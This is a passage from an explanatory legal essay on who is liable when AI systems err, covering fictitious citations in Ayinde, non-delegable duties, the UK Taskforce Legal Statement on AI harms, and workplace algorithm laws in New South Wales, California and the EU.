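England has no equivalent of Rule 11, but its judges have reached a similar position through professional rules and the court's power over lawyers. In the High Court case *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the claimant challenged the council's failure to house him while it reviewed its decision on his homelessness application. Sarah Forey, the trainee barrister who drafted his case, cited five judgments that did not exist and described the council's power to provide temporary housing as a duty.

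The council's solicitor could not find the cases and asked for copies, which Forey never supplied. The law centre that had instructed her sent a reply she had drafted, which called the problem "cosmetic errors". In April 2025 Mr Justice Ritchie ordered Forey and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each for the costs they had wasted, and required a referral to their regulators.

The law centre argued that it had relied on a specialist. It was a small charity with many cases, it had never checked the citations of the barristers it hired, and it had not occurred to its staff that a barrister would cite cases that did not exist. Ritchie nevertheless held that the whole legal team, including the solicitors, was responsible for getting the document right. Under their professional rules, solicitors also remain accountable for work that others do on their behalf.

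In June 2025, two senior judges considered the case together with another in which a solicitor had relied on legal research that his client had done with AI tools. They said that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before using them. The duty also applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, just as it does when they rely on a trainee's work or an internet search.

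Forey denied using AI to research the case, though she later said she might have read AI-generated summaries in search results without realising what they were. The judges thought she had either deliberately cited fake cases or used AI and falsely denied it in a witness statement. Either would be contempt of court, which can lead to prison, but they did not start proceedings, partly because a short contempt hearing could not easily settle the facts. *Ayinde* therefore contains clear guidance on AI but no finding that AI had produced the citations.

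The judges also required heads of barristers' chambers and managing partners to take practical measures to ensure that everyone they are responsible for understands these duties. These leaders can expect the court to ask in future cases whether they did so. New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025) leads with this point. This requirement resembles the hospital's duty to have a proper system of care, since a chambers could be at fault for poor training even if one barrister made the mistake. Forey said that nobody had checked her written work during her training, which her chambers disputed.

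### Is the lawyer's duty the same as a hospital's?

The lawyer's duty and the hospital's duty have the same name but work differently. A hospital can be liable for an outside radiologist's carelessness even if its own checks were excellent, whereas a lawyer who personally made a reasonable inquiry and was still deceived by an unusually convincing fake would not have broken Rule 11.

Every lawyer the judges penalised in *Wadsworth* and *Ayinde* had personally failed to do something, even if it was only to read what they had signed. The cases support a rule that professionals cannot use software as an excuse for not checking, but they do not establish that an organisation that has checked properly is still liable for a program's mistake.

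The lawyers also owed this duty to the court, which decides how to punish a breach. Fines under Rule 11 usually go to the court, and the £4,000 in *Ayinde* covered only part of the other side's costs. A client who lost a case because of invented citations would have to sue separately for professional negligence, under the ordinary duty of care.

### Mistakes that a person could have caught

Air Canada could have compared its chatbot's answers with its own web page. The lawyers could have looked up their cases, and the English judges pointed out that Forey could have searched the National Archives' website for free. When checking is this easy, a judge can easily find that somebody was careless, whichever legal duty applies.

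It is harder to check a program that reads scans or sets the pace of work. A radiologist may be able to review a scan, but no database shows whether a tired worker could safely have lifted one more box. Similarly, nobody can look up whether Mobley should have got a particular job. Discrimination law lets applicants rely instead on the pattern across many decisions, and in a disparate impact claim they do not have to prove carelessness, as a worker suing for negligence would.

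The transport cases come closer to physical injury, but a person was at fault in both *Brouse* and the North Carolina case against Uber, so neither judge had to decide whether a duty-holder is liable for a software error that a careful person would have missed.

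## Is the deployer liable when the system errs and no person was careless?

Suppose a hospital scans the chest of a man with a persistent cough, and a diagnostic program reports that the scan is clear when he has a tumour. The developer built and tested the program carefully, the hospital checked that it worked on its own patients, and the radiologist who accepted the result did what other competent radiologists do. By the time a doctor finds the tumour, the cancer has spread.

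Under a non-delegable duty, the man must still show that someone was careless, though not necessarily the hospital itself (*Woodland*; *AA*, paragraph 30). The program does not count, because it is not a legal person and so cannot owe him a duty or breach one.

No English, Australian, Canadian or American court appears to have decided whether a duty-holder is liable when its software errs even though everyone involved took care. Few claims over AI errors have reached the courts. In American health care, no clear framework has emerged for claims against AI developers, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*. The fullest English discussion is in a document that has no legal force of its own.

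### The Legal Statement on AI harms

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce is an industry-led group, supported by the Ministry of Justice, that publishes opinions on how English law applies to new technology. Its chair is Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls, the senior civil judge in England and Wales. The Taskforce published its Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms on 7 July 2026. Six barristers drafted it, and LawtechUK, which created the Taskforce, names eight experts they consulted, including Ryan Abbott, a law professor who has proposed judging machines much as negligence law judges people.

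The Statement does not bind any court, and Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) notes that it carries a warning against relying on it for a particular case. It may still influence judges, because English courts have followed the Taskforce's earlier conclusions on cryptocurrency (Fountain Court Chambers, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026).

The drafters dealt with private-law liability for unintended harm and defined AI simply as autonomous technology. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* lists the subjects they left out, including issues arising from public authorities' use of AI. However, the drafters' example of a non-delegable duty is about an NHS trust, a public body that runs hospitals.

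The drafters rejected vicarious liability for the acts of an AI system. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that a party can be vicariously liable only for the acts of another legal person who is itself liable. A program has no liability of its own, so the deployer cannot be vicariously liable for its acts. An employer remains vicariously liable for an employee who uses a program carelessly, such as a doctor who ignores its warnings.

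The consultation draft of January 2026 did not mention non-delegable duties, but the final version does. Paragraph 36 deals with an NHS trust that buys a diagnostic tool from a developer and uses it on patients. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust cannot escape liability by arguing that the defect was the developer's fault, because diagnosis is an integral part of the care that the trust has undertaken to provide (Mandagere, 2026, *You could be liable for not using AI*). Under the final version, the trust could seek a contribution from the developer.

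### What paragraph 36 leaves open

Some law firms say a deployer can be liable without having been negligent. Mishcon de Reya writes that the duty-holder is likely to be liable "even if they have not been negligent in allowing the use of AI". A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that a trust could be liable for a fault in the tool even after taking all reasonable steps to keep patients safe.

Both firms describe the trust's conduct, but neither says whether the developer must have been careless. Under *Woodland*, a blameless trust would already be liable for a careless developer, just as a blameless council would be liable for a careless swimming teacher. So paragraph 36 may add much less to existing law than the firms' summaries suggest.

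Other parts of the Statement support the same conclusion. The Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 lets a party who has compensated a victim claim from someone else who is liable for the same damage, but a developer who took care would usually not be liable. The drafters also accept that when harm arises without fault, the person harmed typically bears the loss unless a contract provides otherwise (Slaughter and May, *New statement on liability for AI harms*). *New tech, old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) explains the trust example in a footnote that summarises *Woodland*, and describes the third party's negligence as part of the rule.

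Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) considers a case like that of the man with the cough, in which a clinician reasonably relied on a tool that turned out to be wrong. The firm expects the defendant to argue that nobody breached a duty and that the claim fails. The patient would then have to consider suing the tool's developer or supplier. JMW's *AI in the NHS* likewise says the legal question is whether the doctor acted reasonably in relying on the tool, not whether the AI was wrong.

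A careful doctor is not liable, but that does not end the claim against the trust. If the developer was careless, the patient could still win against the trust under paragraph 36. If the developer was careful too, the Statement gives the patient no clear route to damages, and a court would have to choose a rule.

### Three possible rules and 100 patients

A court or legislature could choose among three rules. Under a careless-person rule, the deployer is liable only if someone was careless, whether at the deployer, the developer or another contractor. Under a human-standard rule, the court judges the program's output as if a person had produced it, and the deployer is liable if a careful person would not have made the same mistake. Under an any-error rule, the deployer is liable whenever the program's mistake causes harm.

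A hypothetical example shows how much the rules differ. A hospital scans 100 patients who all have tumours, and its diagnostic tool misses 4 of them. A careful and competent human reader would have missed 8. The reader would have caught 3 of the tool's 4 misses, and the tool catches 7 of the reader's 8. In this example, late treatment harms every missed patient, which sets aside the problem of proving causation.

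If everyone at the hospital and the developer took care, no patient gets damages under the careless-person rule. Three patients get damages under the human-standard rule, because a competent reader would have seen their tumours. All four get damages under the any-error rule.

Now suppose the developer carelessly failed to test the tool on images from an older type of scanner, which this hospital uses. Two of the 4 misses resulted from that failure, and a competent reader would have caught both. Those 2 patients can recover damages even under the careless-person rule if the court treats the developer as the hospital's delegate.

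| | Tool, everyone careful | Tool, developer careless over 2 misses | Careful human readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours missed | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Recover under the careless-person rule | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Recover under the human-standard rule | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Recover under the any-error rule | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The last column shows how negligence law treats human readers. Careful readers miss twice as many tumours as the tool does, and none of the 8 patients whose tumours they miss has a claim.

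### Requiring a careless person

Existing law in England and Australia supports the rule that the deployer is liable only if a person was careless, and American courts also require a contractor who did something wrong.

The rule covers more people than it may appear to, including those who chose the scans the program learned from, set the threshold for its alerts and decided it was ready for patients. The Legal Statement takes the view that the developer of a scan-reading tool may owe a duty of care if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely to exist, would be hard for radiologists to detect and would cause harm. According to Pinsent Masons, the Statement also considers a developer more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. Even programmers may not know how a machine-learning program reaches a result. Mandagere reports that courts are therefore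 expected to look at the data the developer supplied and how the outputs were tested.

It is less certain that a developer counts as the hospital's delegate. *Davie* in effect treated a toolmaker as a seller, not a delegate, and the 1969 Act helps only employees. Paragraph 36 treats the developer of diagnostic software as a delegate, with good reason. The drift in *Davie* helped a worker do his job, whereas a diagnostic program produces part of what the hospital undertook to give the patient. The argument is weaker for a program that only sharpens an image before a radiologist reads it.

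The main objection is that patients may lose a claim they would have had if a person had done the work. A hospital pays if its radiologist carelessly misses a tumour, but if it replaces the radiologist with a program that makes the same mistake, the patient may get nothing, although he is just as vulnerable and has just as little say in the matter. *Woodland* was meant to prevent pupils from losing a claim in this way because their school had decided to use outsiders.

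There is a real gap in liability because even a careful developer can produce a program that makes mistakes nobody foresaw. The drafters accept that a negligence claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the error hard to predict. *Decoding U.S. Tort Liability in Healthcare's Black-Box AI Era* (2024) compares American and European Union law and finds that the concept of human fault works badly for opaque medical AI in both.

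A rule that imposes liability only when someone was careless may also put too much blame on whoever is easiest to identify. In *Accidental injustice*, Fotheringham and Smith write that clinicians in England and Wales would probably be found solely negligent for harm arising from AI in health care. An NHS trust normally pays the damages for its own staff, but the finding would still be against the clinician, who had no part in building the program.

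Casey (2019), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, argues that conventional liability does not need replacing and that fault should instead be easier to establish. He would let "the robot speak for itself", adapting *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". Under that principle, a court may infer negligence from an accident that would not normally happen if those in control had taken care. In *Scott v London and St Katherine Docks* (1865), for example, sacks of sugar fell on a man from a warehouse hoist. Nobody could say why, but sacks do not normally fall on people when warehouse staff are careful.

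English judges now use the Latin phrase less, but they still draw the inference. In *Thomas v Curley* (2013), a surgeon injured a patient's bile duct during an apparently uncomplicated gall bladder operation. The injury was nowhere near where he should have been working. The Court of Appeal thought this needed explaining and upheld the finding of negligence.

An inference like this could help a patient whose program missed a tumour the size of an orange, but it would do little for most of the patients in the example. A tool known to miss 4 tumours in 100 will miss some even if everyone takes care, so a single miss is weak evidence of carelessness. The program's records may show what it did and who changed its settings, but they may also show that nobody did anything wrong.

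### Judging the output as if a person had produced it

The human-standard rule would keep the patient in much the same position whether a person or a program reads the scan. It also has a basis in negligence law, which can hold people liable whether or not they deserve blame. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal judged a learner driver by the standard of a competent and experienced one, although she was doing her best. Since that judgment did not depend on her character, a court might apply the same kind of objective standard to a program.

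Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, recommend objective standards of this kind. They focus mainly on areas such as copyright and criminal law, where liability often depends on intent. AI programs do not have intentions in the way that people do, so rules that depend on intent might let those who use the programs escape liability. Ayres and Balkin would place legal responsibility on the people who design, deploy and use the programs, not on the programs themselves, which is consistent with making a hospital pay.

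Gervais and Nay (2026) make a related argument about intention in *The Phantom Agent*. According to a summary by the law firm Jones Walker, they point out that courts already infer a person's intention from conduct and attribute intentions to companies, which have no minds. The comparison with companies is limited, because a court usually attributes to a company what someone in it knew or did, and no person was careless in the case of the man with the cough.

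In *Reasonable Robots*, Abbott (2020) starts from the view that suppliers of AI are strictly liable for the harm it causes, and argues that they should instead be liable only in negligence. A court would look at what the AI did, not at how its supplier designed it, which he thinks would be simpler.

Abbott writes about suppliers, whose liability his proposal would reduce. The same test would increase the liability of a hospital or an employer with a non-delegable duty, because a deployer is not strictly liable to begin with. His work therefore helps to show that courts could judge a machine's conduct, but it gives less support for making deployers pay when they would not have had to before. In England, his assumption that developers are strictly liable is also doubtful, since strict product liability probably does not cover software supplied on its own.

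The rule would be difficult to apply to some mistakes. Different things are hard for people and programs, so a program may miss something obvious in one scan and detect something in the next that no radiologist could see. A court looking at one scan at a time would count the first against the hospital and ignore the second. Comparing the program with a rival product would not help, because two programs that each miss 4 patients in 100 will probably miss different ones. If one program caught a tumour that the other missed, that would not show that the other was below standard.

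Some systems also do work that no manager ever did. The forklift driver who was given too little rest between shifts would have an easy case, because a careful manager drawing up the roster by hand would have noticed the short break. It is harder to say what a careful person would have done in place of a program that adjusts every warehouse worker's target every few minutes.

The Legal Statement offers little support for the human-standard rule. According to Slaughter and May, it advises that when a chatbot makes a false statement, a court should focus on the careless acts that allowed it, such as decisions about design, testing and deployment, and not on the output itself. This advice concerns negligent misrepresentation, but the reasoning would apply equally to a misread scan.

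English and Australian judges could still adopt the rule without legislation. They have already extended employers' duties to cover contractors' mistakes and, in Australia, a diocese's duty to cover a priest's deliberate crime. But each extension made an organisation liable for something a person had done wrong, and judging software itself would be a bigger step. A&O Shearman reports that the drafters expect courts to have difficulty imposing liability on providers of highly autonomous AI unless tort law develops.

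### Liability for every harmful error

A rule that imposed liability for any error would spare the patient these arguments. *Applying a Common Enterprise Theory of Liability to Clinical AI Systems* (2022), an American proposal, comes close to such a rule. It would treat doctors, hospitals and the manufacturers of clinical AI as a single common enterprise, strictly liable for harm the AI caused. The patient would not have to work out which of them was responsible for an error that may have no single cause.

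The proposal would spread liability across the people who built the AI and those who used it. The two main arguments for it are that patients would be more likely to recover damages and that everybody in the enterprise would have a strong reason to prevent errors. A hospital is also better placed than a patient to insure against errors, and it chose to use the tool. But making the deployer alone liable would put less direct pressure on the developer, who is usually the one able to fix the program.

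The proposed rule, under which a hospital would pay for every wrong result, does not fit a duty of care. It would make the hospital guarantee its results, which is more than Lord Blackburn required of the householder in *Hughes v Percival*. Adopting the rule would therefore change the law on non-delegable duties.

The any-error rule would also treat similar patients differently. One of the 4 patients in the example had a tumour that a competent human reader would have missed too. He would recover damages only because a program read his scan, while a patient with an identical tumour at a hospital without the tool would get nothing.

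A rule that makes the deployer liable for any error also needs a definition of error. A wrong all-clear is easy to recognise afterwards, but a faulty roster is harder to identify. Suppose a rostering program gives a driver eleven hours off, which is enough rest for most people, but he sleeps badly and overturns his forklift the next morning. Any roster that put him at work that morning contributed to the accident. Without a standard for a proper roster, the rule would make his employer liable for almost every accident at work. To apply such a standard, the court would again have to ask what a careful planner would have done.

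Courts have been reluctant to impose liability when no one was careless, even for familiar machines such as the car with defective brakes in *Maloney v. Rath*. The Legal Statement takes a similar view that, without negligence or deliberate fault, those who develop, deploy or operate AI will generally not be liable to people with whom they have no contract, although there may be strict liability if the AI is part of a physical product. Parliament can make an exception for a particular activity, as it did when it required insurers to compensate the victims of automated vehicles.

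### Would liability discourage safer tools?

Abbott mainly worries that liability rules could delay the use of machines that are safer than people. He expects self-driving cars to cause some accidents, but fewer than human drivers, and he thinks tort law should encourage people to switch to them. *Liability for Robots*, an economic analysis, argues that encouraging the switch would probably reduce accident costs dramatically, even if the law could do nothing to make the robots themselves safer.

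Suppose each claim costs the invented hospital £200,000. Its careful human readers miss 8 tumours, and it pays nothing. The tool misses 4, and the hospital pays £600,000 under the human-standard rule, £800,000 under the any-error rule and nothing under the careless-person rule. A hospital that considered only its bill for damages would keep its human readers under either of the first two rules, and they would miss 4 more tumours than the tool.

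This calculation assumes that the human readers are always careful, but real readers get tired and overlook things. If the hospital's readers carelessly missed 3 tumours on top of the 8, it would already be paying £600,000, and the human-standard rule would give it no reason to avoid the tool. With 4 careless misses, the any-error rule would give it no reason either. The size of the deterrent therefore depends on how often human readers are careless as well as how often the tool is wrong. Damages are also only part of the financial calculation, since the tool may save on salaries, and an NHS trust that finds a cancer early may avoid more expensive treatment later.

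A second reply is that a hospital can be negligent for failing to use a good tool. The Legal Statement gives the example of a radiologist who does not use an AI system that is highly effective at finding tumours and available at a reasonable cost. According to Clyde & Co, the usual English test for professional negligence would apply, so the radiologist would have a defence if a responsible body of professional opinion supported the decision and that opinion could withstand logical analysis.

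In the example, the tool would have caught 7 of the 8 tumours that the human readers missed. If relying on human readers alone had become indefensible, those 7 patients could claim, and the hospital would face a bill of £1.4 million for not using the tool. Abbott expects the law to reach this point eventually, with courts judging people by what a computer would have done, so that somebody's best efforts may not be enough (quoted in Dean, 2017).

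That pressure builds slowly, however. As long as responsible radiologists still defend reading scans unaided, a hospital that does so is safe from such claims, while a hospital that adopts the tool early pays under a stricter rule. The objection is therefore strongest in a tool's first years, when its advantage over people may be clear from the studies but the profession has not yet changed its practice.

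The careless-person rule has a drawback too, because it gives the developer and the hospital less financial reason to improve the tool. Once they have taken reasonable care, they pay no damages for the 4 tumours that the tool still misses, so they would save no damages by reducing that number to 2. Under the any-error rule, the same improvement would save the hospital £400,000, which it could spend on a better version of the tool.

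## Which laws already place the duty on whoever uses the algorithm?

Several legislatures have given deployers a duty of their own, which an inspector can enforce before anybody gets hurt, whereas damages come only after an injury. New South Wales has added algorithms to its safety law, but the main duties had no start date as of mid-2026. European Union law relies more on risk assessment and human oversight. California has barred one argument that deployers could have used in court.

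### The New South Wales duty

New South Wales passed the Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 on 12 February, and it received assent six days later. According to *Australia's first specific safety laws*, by the law firm Ashurst, no other Australian state had safety legislation aimed at digital work systems. The Act amends the state's version of the model Work Health and Safety Act, under which nobody can transfer a duty to another person.

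The duty falls on a "person conducting a business or undertaking", which includes sole traders as well as companies. It protects the workers the business engages and those whose activities it influences or directs, according to the state regulator SafeWork NSW's summary, *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)*. An app-based delivery rider classed as an independent contractor can therefore be protected.

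A digital work system is "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform". The original bill also listed software, but Parliament dropped the word because of concerns that the Act would cover email and messaging. Mallesons, another law firm, still considers the definition's scope unclear in its commentary *New AI related changes to NSW Work Health and Safety laws*. Dropping the word may make little difference, since almost every program runs an algorithm. A spreadsheet that allocates shifts by a fixed formula would probably count. The broad definition helps workers because an employer cannot escape it by arguing that its rostering program is too simple to be AI.

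Section 19(3)(c1) adds these systems to the general duty that every business already has. The business must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that its use of them does not put workers' health and safety at risk. Section 21A applies the same duty specifically to work that a digital system allocates. It also requires the business to consider whether the allocation creates any of four risks, which appear in NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026):

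- excessive or unreasonable workloads
- excessive or unreasonable metrics for assessing and tracking workers' performance
- excessive or unreasonable monitoring or surveillance
- unlawful discrimination in the business's practices or decisions

The duty to consider these risks has no "reasonably practicable" limit. A business that never considered them has breached it, even if its system turns out to be harmless. But if a business considers a risk and leaves it in place, the regulator has to use the duties to ensure safety instead, and identify something reasonably practicable that the business failed to do.

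That would be easy in the case of the forklift driver whose rostering program ignored the minimum rest between shifts. The warehouse could have checked the rosters against the rest rule at little cost. Once the duties start, SafeWork NSW could act on the short breaks alone, because a business can commit an offence by exposing a worker to risk even if no accident follows. The warehouse could argue that it bought the program from a reputable developer, but this would be only one factor in deciding what was reasonably practicable, and would not settle the matter as it did in *Davie*. Holding Redlich's *NSW Digital Work Systems Act 2026* (2026) concludes that the business is responsible for the safety risks even when an "upstream" algorithm allocates the work.

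The regulator can issue fines and improvement or prohibition notices, and prosecute the business and its officers. For the most serious breaches, an individual who runs a business faces a fine of up to A$2,318,844.55, ten years in prison or both, according to L&E Global (2026), an alliance of employment law firms. The safety Act does not give an injured worker a claim for damages, so the driver would still depend on workers' compensation or a negligence claim.

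### Union officials and the algorithm

Union officials who hold an entry permit from the state's Industrial Relations Commission can already enter a workplace and inspect any work system connected with a suspected breach. This includes digital systems, according to SafeWork NSW's *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines*. But an official looking at a screen of targets may not be able to tell how the program set them. The new Act will let the official require "reasonable assistance" from the business to access and inspect the system.

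The official must give between 48 hours' and 14 days' notice and follow guidelines that SafeWork NSW has to write. If the guidelines do not yet cover a type of workplace, the official cannot use the new power there. The business may refuse if helping would break another state or federal law. Mallesons puts the maximum fine for refusing without a reasonable excuse at A$66,770 for a company and A$13,310 for an individual. Either side can ask a SafeWork inspector to help resolve a dispute, or the Industrial Relations Commission can deal with it.

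### Which parts have started?

Only the provisions that allow SafeWork NSW to prepare its guidelines took effect on assent. By mid-2026 the regulator was still consulting on them. It planned two rounds of talks with selected groups, followed by four to six weeks of public consultation on a draft. The government had not yet announced a start date for the two safety duties or the unions' new power.

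Lawyers disagree about whether the duties must wait for the guidelines. SafeWork NSW says the remaining provisions will start at least one month after it publishes them. Holding Redlich reads the Act as applying that delay only to the inspection power, so the government could start the safety duties at any time. The bill had no such delay when it first left the lower house, and the upper house added it.

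The state's opposition parties have promised to repeal the changes if they win the next election, due in March 2027. If the guidelines are not finished by then, a new government could repeal the duties before they apply.

Until the new duties start, the older general duty applies. It requires a business to keep workers safe so far as is reasonably practicable, whether a manager or a program draws up the roster.

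### Why the government acted and employers objected

The state's treasurer told the upper house that the bill was meant to "put beyond doubt" that existing safety law covers algorithms and online platforms. *NSW Regulates WHS Risks arising from Digital Work Systems* (2026), by the law firm McCabes, quotes Sophie Cotsis, the minister responsible, as saying that if a business delegates tasks to an algorithm that causes harm, "managers are responsible for the human impact". The Act itself, however, places the duty on the business. Company officers have a separate duty under the older law to exercise due diligence, and a supervisor who only passes on the program's instructions is not the main target.

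The bill grew out of a state parliamentary inquiry that reported in 2022 after seven public hearings and a visit to an Amazon distribution centre. The NSW Government's announcement, *Putting Safety First in the Digital Age*, refers to workers whom apps had penalised for taking breaks or refusing an unsafe route. It also cites more than 366 incidents involving food delivery riders in the state, seven of them fatal. These figures show that the work is dangerous, but not how many of the incidents the apps caused.

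Employers objected most strongly to the unions' new power. Business NSW's *HEAVY‑HANDED AI RULES SET TO SLUG NSW BUSINESS* (2026), published two days before the bill passed, warned that union officials would get into scheduling software and company emails. The group wanted only government inspectors to have access. In *New Digital Work Systems Laws*, its senior policy manager, Greenwood (2026), gave the example of a builder that runs its whole business through one online portal, where an official investigating work allocation might also see the builder's profit margin on wages.

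Parliament addressed some of these concerns. HR Leader's *NSW government introduces bill to bolster digital workplace safety* reported a complaint by the Business Council of Australia that unions could inspect computer systems without notice, which the notice period addresses. Business NSW had also asked for a review after one year, and the Act now requires one. Greenwood's example is harder to address because the Act leaves the details to the guidelines, and she argued that giving an official a password would not protect businesses adequately.

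The Australian Institute of Health and Safety, a professional body, objected to the whole approach. Its chair, Celia Antonovsky, said a driver exhausted by an impossible target faces the same risk whether a manager or an algorithm set it. In HRD's *NSW passes controversial Digital Work Systems Bill amid warnings from safety experts*, she compared the Act to a special law on hammers in workshops.

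She is right about the driver, and the treasurer's own explanation suggests that the Act adds little to the general duty. The comparison with hammers is less convincing. Unlike a hammer, a rostering program can change overnight if its developer alters it, and workers usually cannot see how it calculates their targets. Those differences are a reason for the inspection power, the part of the Act that businesses disliked most.

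### Guidance for the rest of Australia

In July 2026 Safe Work Australia, the national body that develops the model work health and safety laws but does not enforce them, published guidance on AI and digital technologies, summarised in the trade magazine Food Processing's *WHS guidelines released on risks of AI in the workplace*. Businesses must manage the risks of these technologies like any others, by eliminating them or, if that is not reasonably practicable, minimising them. Safe Work Australia warns that automating routine tasks can leave workers with a larger share of complex ones, which increases the risk of fatigue.

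The guidance also treats updates from a software provider as a possible source of new risk, so a warehouse that checked its program in January would need to consider checking it again when the developer changes it in March. A prosecutor could use the guidance as evidence that the risk was well known, although it creates no new offence.

A review of the national model laws, published on 19 October 2026, calls for a national AI strategy covering surveillance, work allocation, work intensity and workers' loss of control, according to the Australian Council of Trade Unions' statement *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks* (2026). A strategy would not itself impose a legal duty, but if the model laws eventually cover the same ground as the New South Wales Act, the state's minister must review the Act and decide whether to keep it as it is.

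### California removes a defence

California's AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026 and added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. Under that section, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm cannot argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The statute leaves every other defence in place. The defendant can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or show that someone else was partly at fault. The claimant must still prove the rest of the case, including carelessness in a negligence claim.

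If the man with the persistent cough had gone to a Californian hospital, the hospital could not avoid liability under AB 316 by arguing that the diagnostic program had reached its own conclusion. But he would probably lose if the hospital showed that it had tested and monitored the program carefully. AB 316 therefore still leaves a gap in liability when a program errs but no person was careless.

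A developer is not allowed to argue that its system acted autonomously, but it can offer evidence that nobody could have foreseen what the system did. Judges may find the two arguments difficult to separate, because the same engineer's testimony about a machine-learning program could support either one.

AB 316 also does less than a non-delegable duty. A deployer can still blame a careless developer, and a California defendant normally pays only its own share of damages for pain and other non-financial harm. In *Srithong v Total Investment Co* (1994), a state appeal court held that a defendant with a non-delegable duty cannot reduce these damages because its contractor was careless. A claimant would therefore want both rules. Injured employees, who can rarely sue their employer, will mostly use AB 316 against developers.

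### Warehouse quotas

California also regulates warehouse quotas through AB 701, which has applied since 1 January 2022 to employers with at least 100 employees at one warehouse or 1,000 across the state's warehouses. These employers must give each worker a written description of every quota and the penalty for missing it. They may not require a worker to meet a quota that prevents meal or rest breaks, toilet visits or compliance with safety law. A worker who believes a quota breaks these rules can ask for 90 days of their own speed records.

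The state's Labor Commissioner enforces the law, and workers can seek a court order to stop a breach. In June 2024 the commissioner fined Amazon about $5.9 million for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon disputed the fines, saying it had no fixed quotas because it assessed workers against their peers. The commissioner regarded that as the kind of system the law was meant to stop. The dispute matters for algorithmic management because software can rank workers continuously without displaying a fixed number.

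New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have similar laws. In Washington, an employer must allow enough time for walking to the toilet or break area as well as for the break itself. Minnesota's regulator must investigate when a warehouse's injury rate is at least 30% above the industry average, even if no worker has complained.

These laws apply whether a supervisor or a program sets the quota, but none sets a maximum pace. An employer can disclose an exhausting target, allow time for breaks and still comply, unless the pace itself breaches safety law.

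### The EU's Platform Work Directive

The European Union's Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers companies that organise work through an app or website with the help of automated monitoring or decision-making systems. It applies to work performed in the EU, wherever the company has its headquarters. Article 12 deals with health and safety. A platform must:

1. evaluate the risks that its automated systems pose to workers, especially the risks of accidents and of psychosocial and ergonomic harm
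2. assess whether the systems' safeguards suit those risks
3. introduce appropriate preventive and protective measures

The article also bans platforms from using these systems in any way that puts "undue pressure" on workers or otherwise endangers their health. Unlike the New South Wales duty, this ban has no "reasonably practicable" limit. If a dispatch system sets delivery times that riders can meet only by speeding, the platform could not defend itself by proving that a safer system would cost too much. Courts will still have to decide how much pressure is undue.

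Article 12's main limit is that it protects only platform workers who have an employment contract or relationship. The directive partly makes up for this by requiring each country to presume employment when the facts indicate that the platform directs and controls the work, unless the platform proves otherwise.

The rules on automated decisions also protect the genuinely self-employed. Only a human can decide to restrict, suspend or close a person's account. Platforms must employ enough people with the competence and authority to override automated decisions, and evaluate the effects of those decisions at least every two years. They must reply within two weeks to anyone who challenges a decision. Data protection authorities enforce these rules and can impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Enforcement of the safety article depends on national law.

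Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. In a country that missed the deadline, a rider cannot normally sue a private platform for breaching the directive itself. That country's judges must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the European Commission can take the government to the EU's Court of Justice. The EU's general safety directive of 1989 also still applies to platforms that employ their riders. Under it, employers stay responsible for safety even when they bring in outside experts.

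### Article 26 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act separates the duties of developers, which it calls providers, from those of deployers. Article 26 covers deployers of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes AI for hiring, for monitoring workers' performance and for allocating tasks according to their behaviour or personal traits. A deployer must:

- use the system according to the developer's instructions
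- assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority
- make sure that any input data under its control are relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor the system, and suspend its use and tell the developer if it may present a risk
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months
- if it is an employer, tell the affected workers and their representatives before using the system at work

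The duties to suspend a risky system and to keep logs are the most useful to an injured person. Logs could provide the version record that Mello recommended to hospitals, and a deployer that ignored its own monitoring would find it hard to deny carelessness in a negligence claim. But Article 26 does not itself give anyone a claim for damages. National authorities enforce it, with fines up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

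Signing off a program's rosters unread would not be enough, just as Octel's perfunctory approvals were not. Competence and authority help only if there is time to use them, and that is doubtful when a program changes each worker's target every few minutes.

Article 26 might not protect the forklift driver. The Act does not cover ordinary software that only follows rules written by people, and a program that gives everyone shifts by the same formula might not count as allocating tasks by behaviour or personal traits. The New South Wales definition would cover both kinds of program.

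The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which include many medical devices. So an employer that uses AI to monitor its staff has no duty under Article 26 yet. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers claims against manufacturers, has a separate timetable.

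### An international labour standard

The International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency in which governments, employers and unions agree labour standards, has been negotiating rules for platform work. In June 2025 its annual conference decided to set these out in a convention, which binds the countries that ratify it, and a non-binding recommendation. The conference put both on its agenda for adoption in June 2026. They cover safety and automated systems as well as pay and social security.

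Conventions normally take effect a year after two countries have ratified them, so this one could not bind any country before mid-2027. Even then, it would bind the country, and a platform would have a duty only under national law.

### How the rules compare

The table classifies each law by its main requirement and describes it as of 5 December 2026. The exceptions are the New South Wales entries, which reflect the regulator's account in mid-2026.

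| Law | Who is subject to it | Type of rule | Main limit | In force? |
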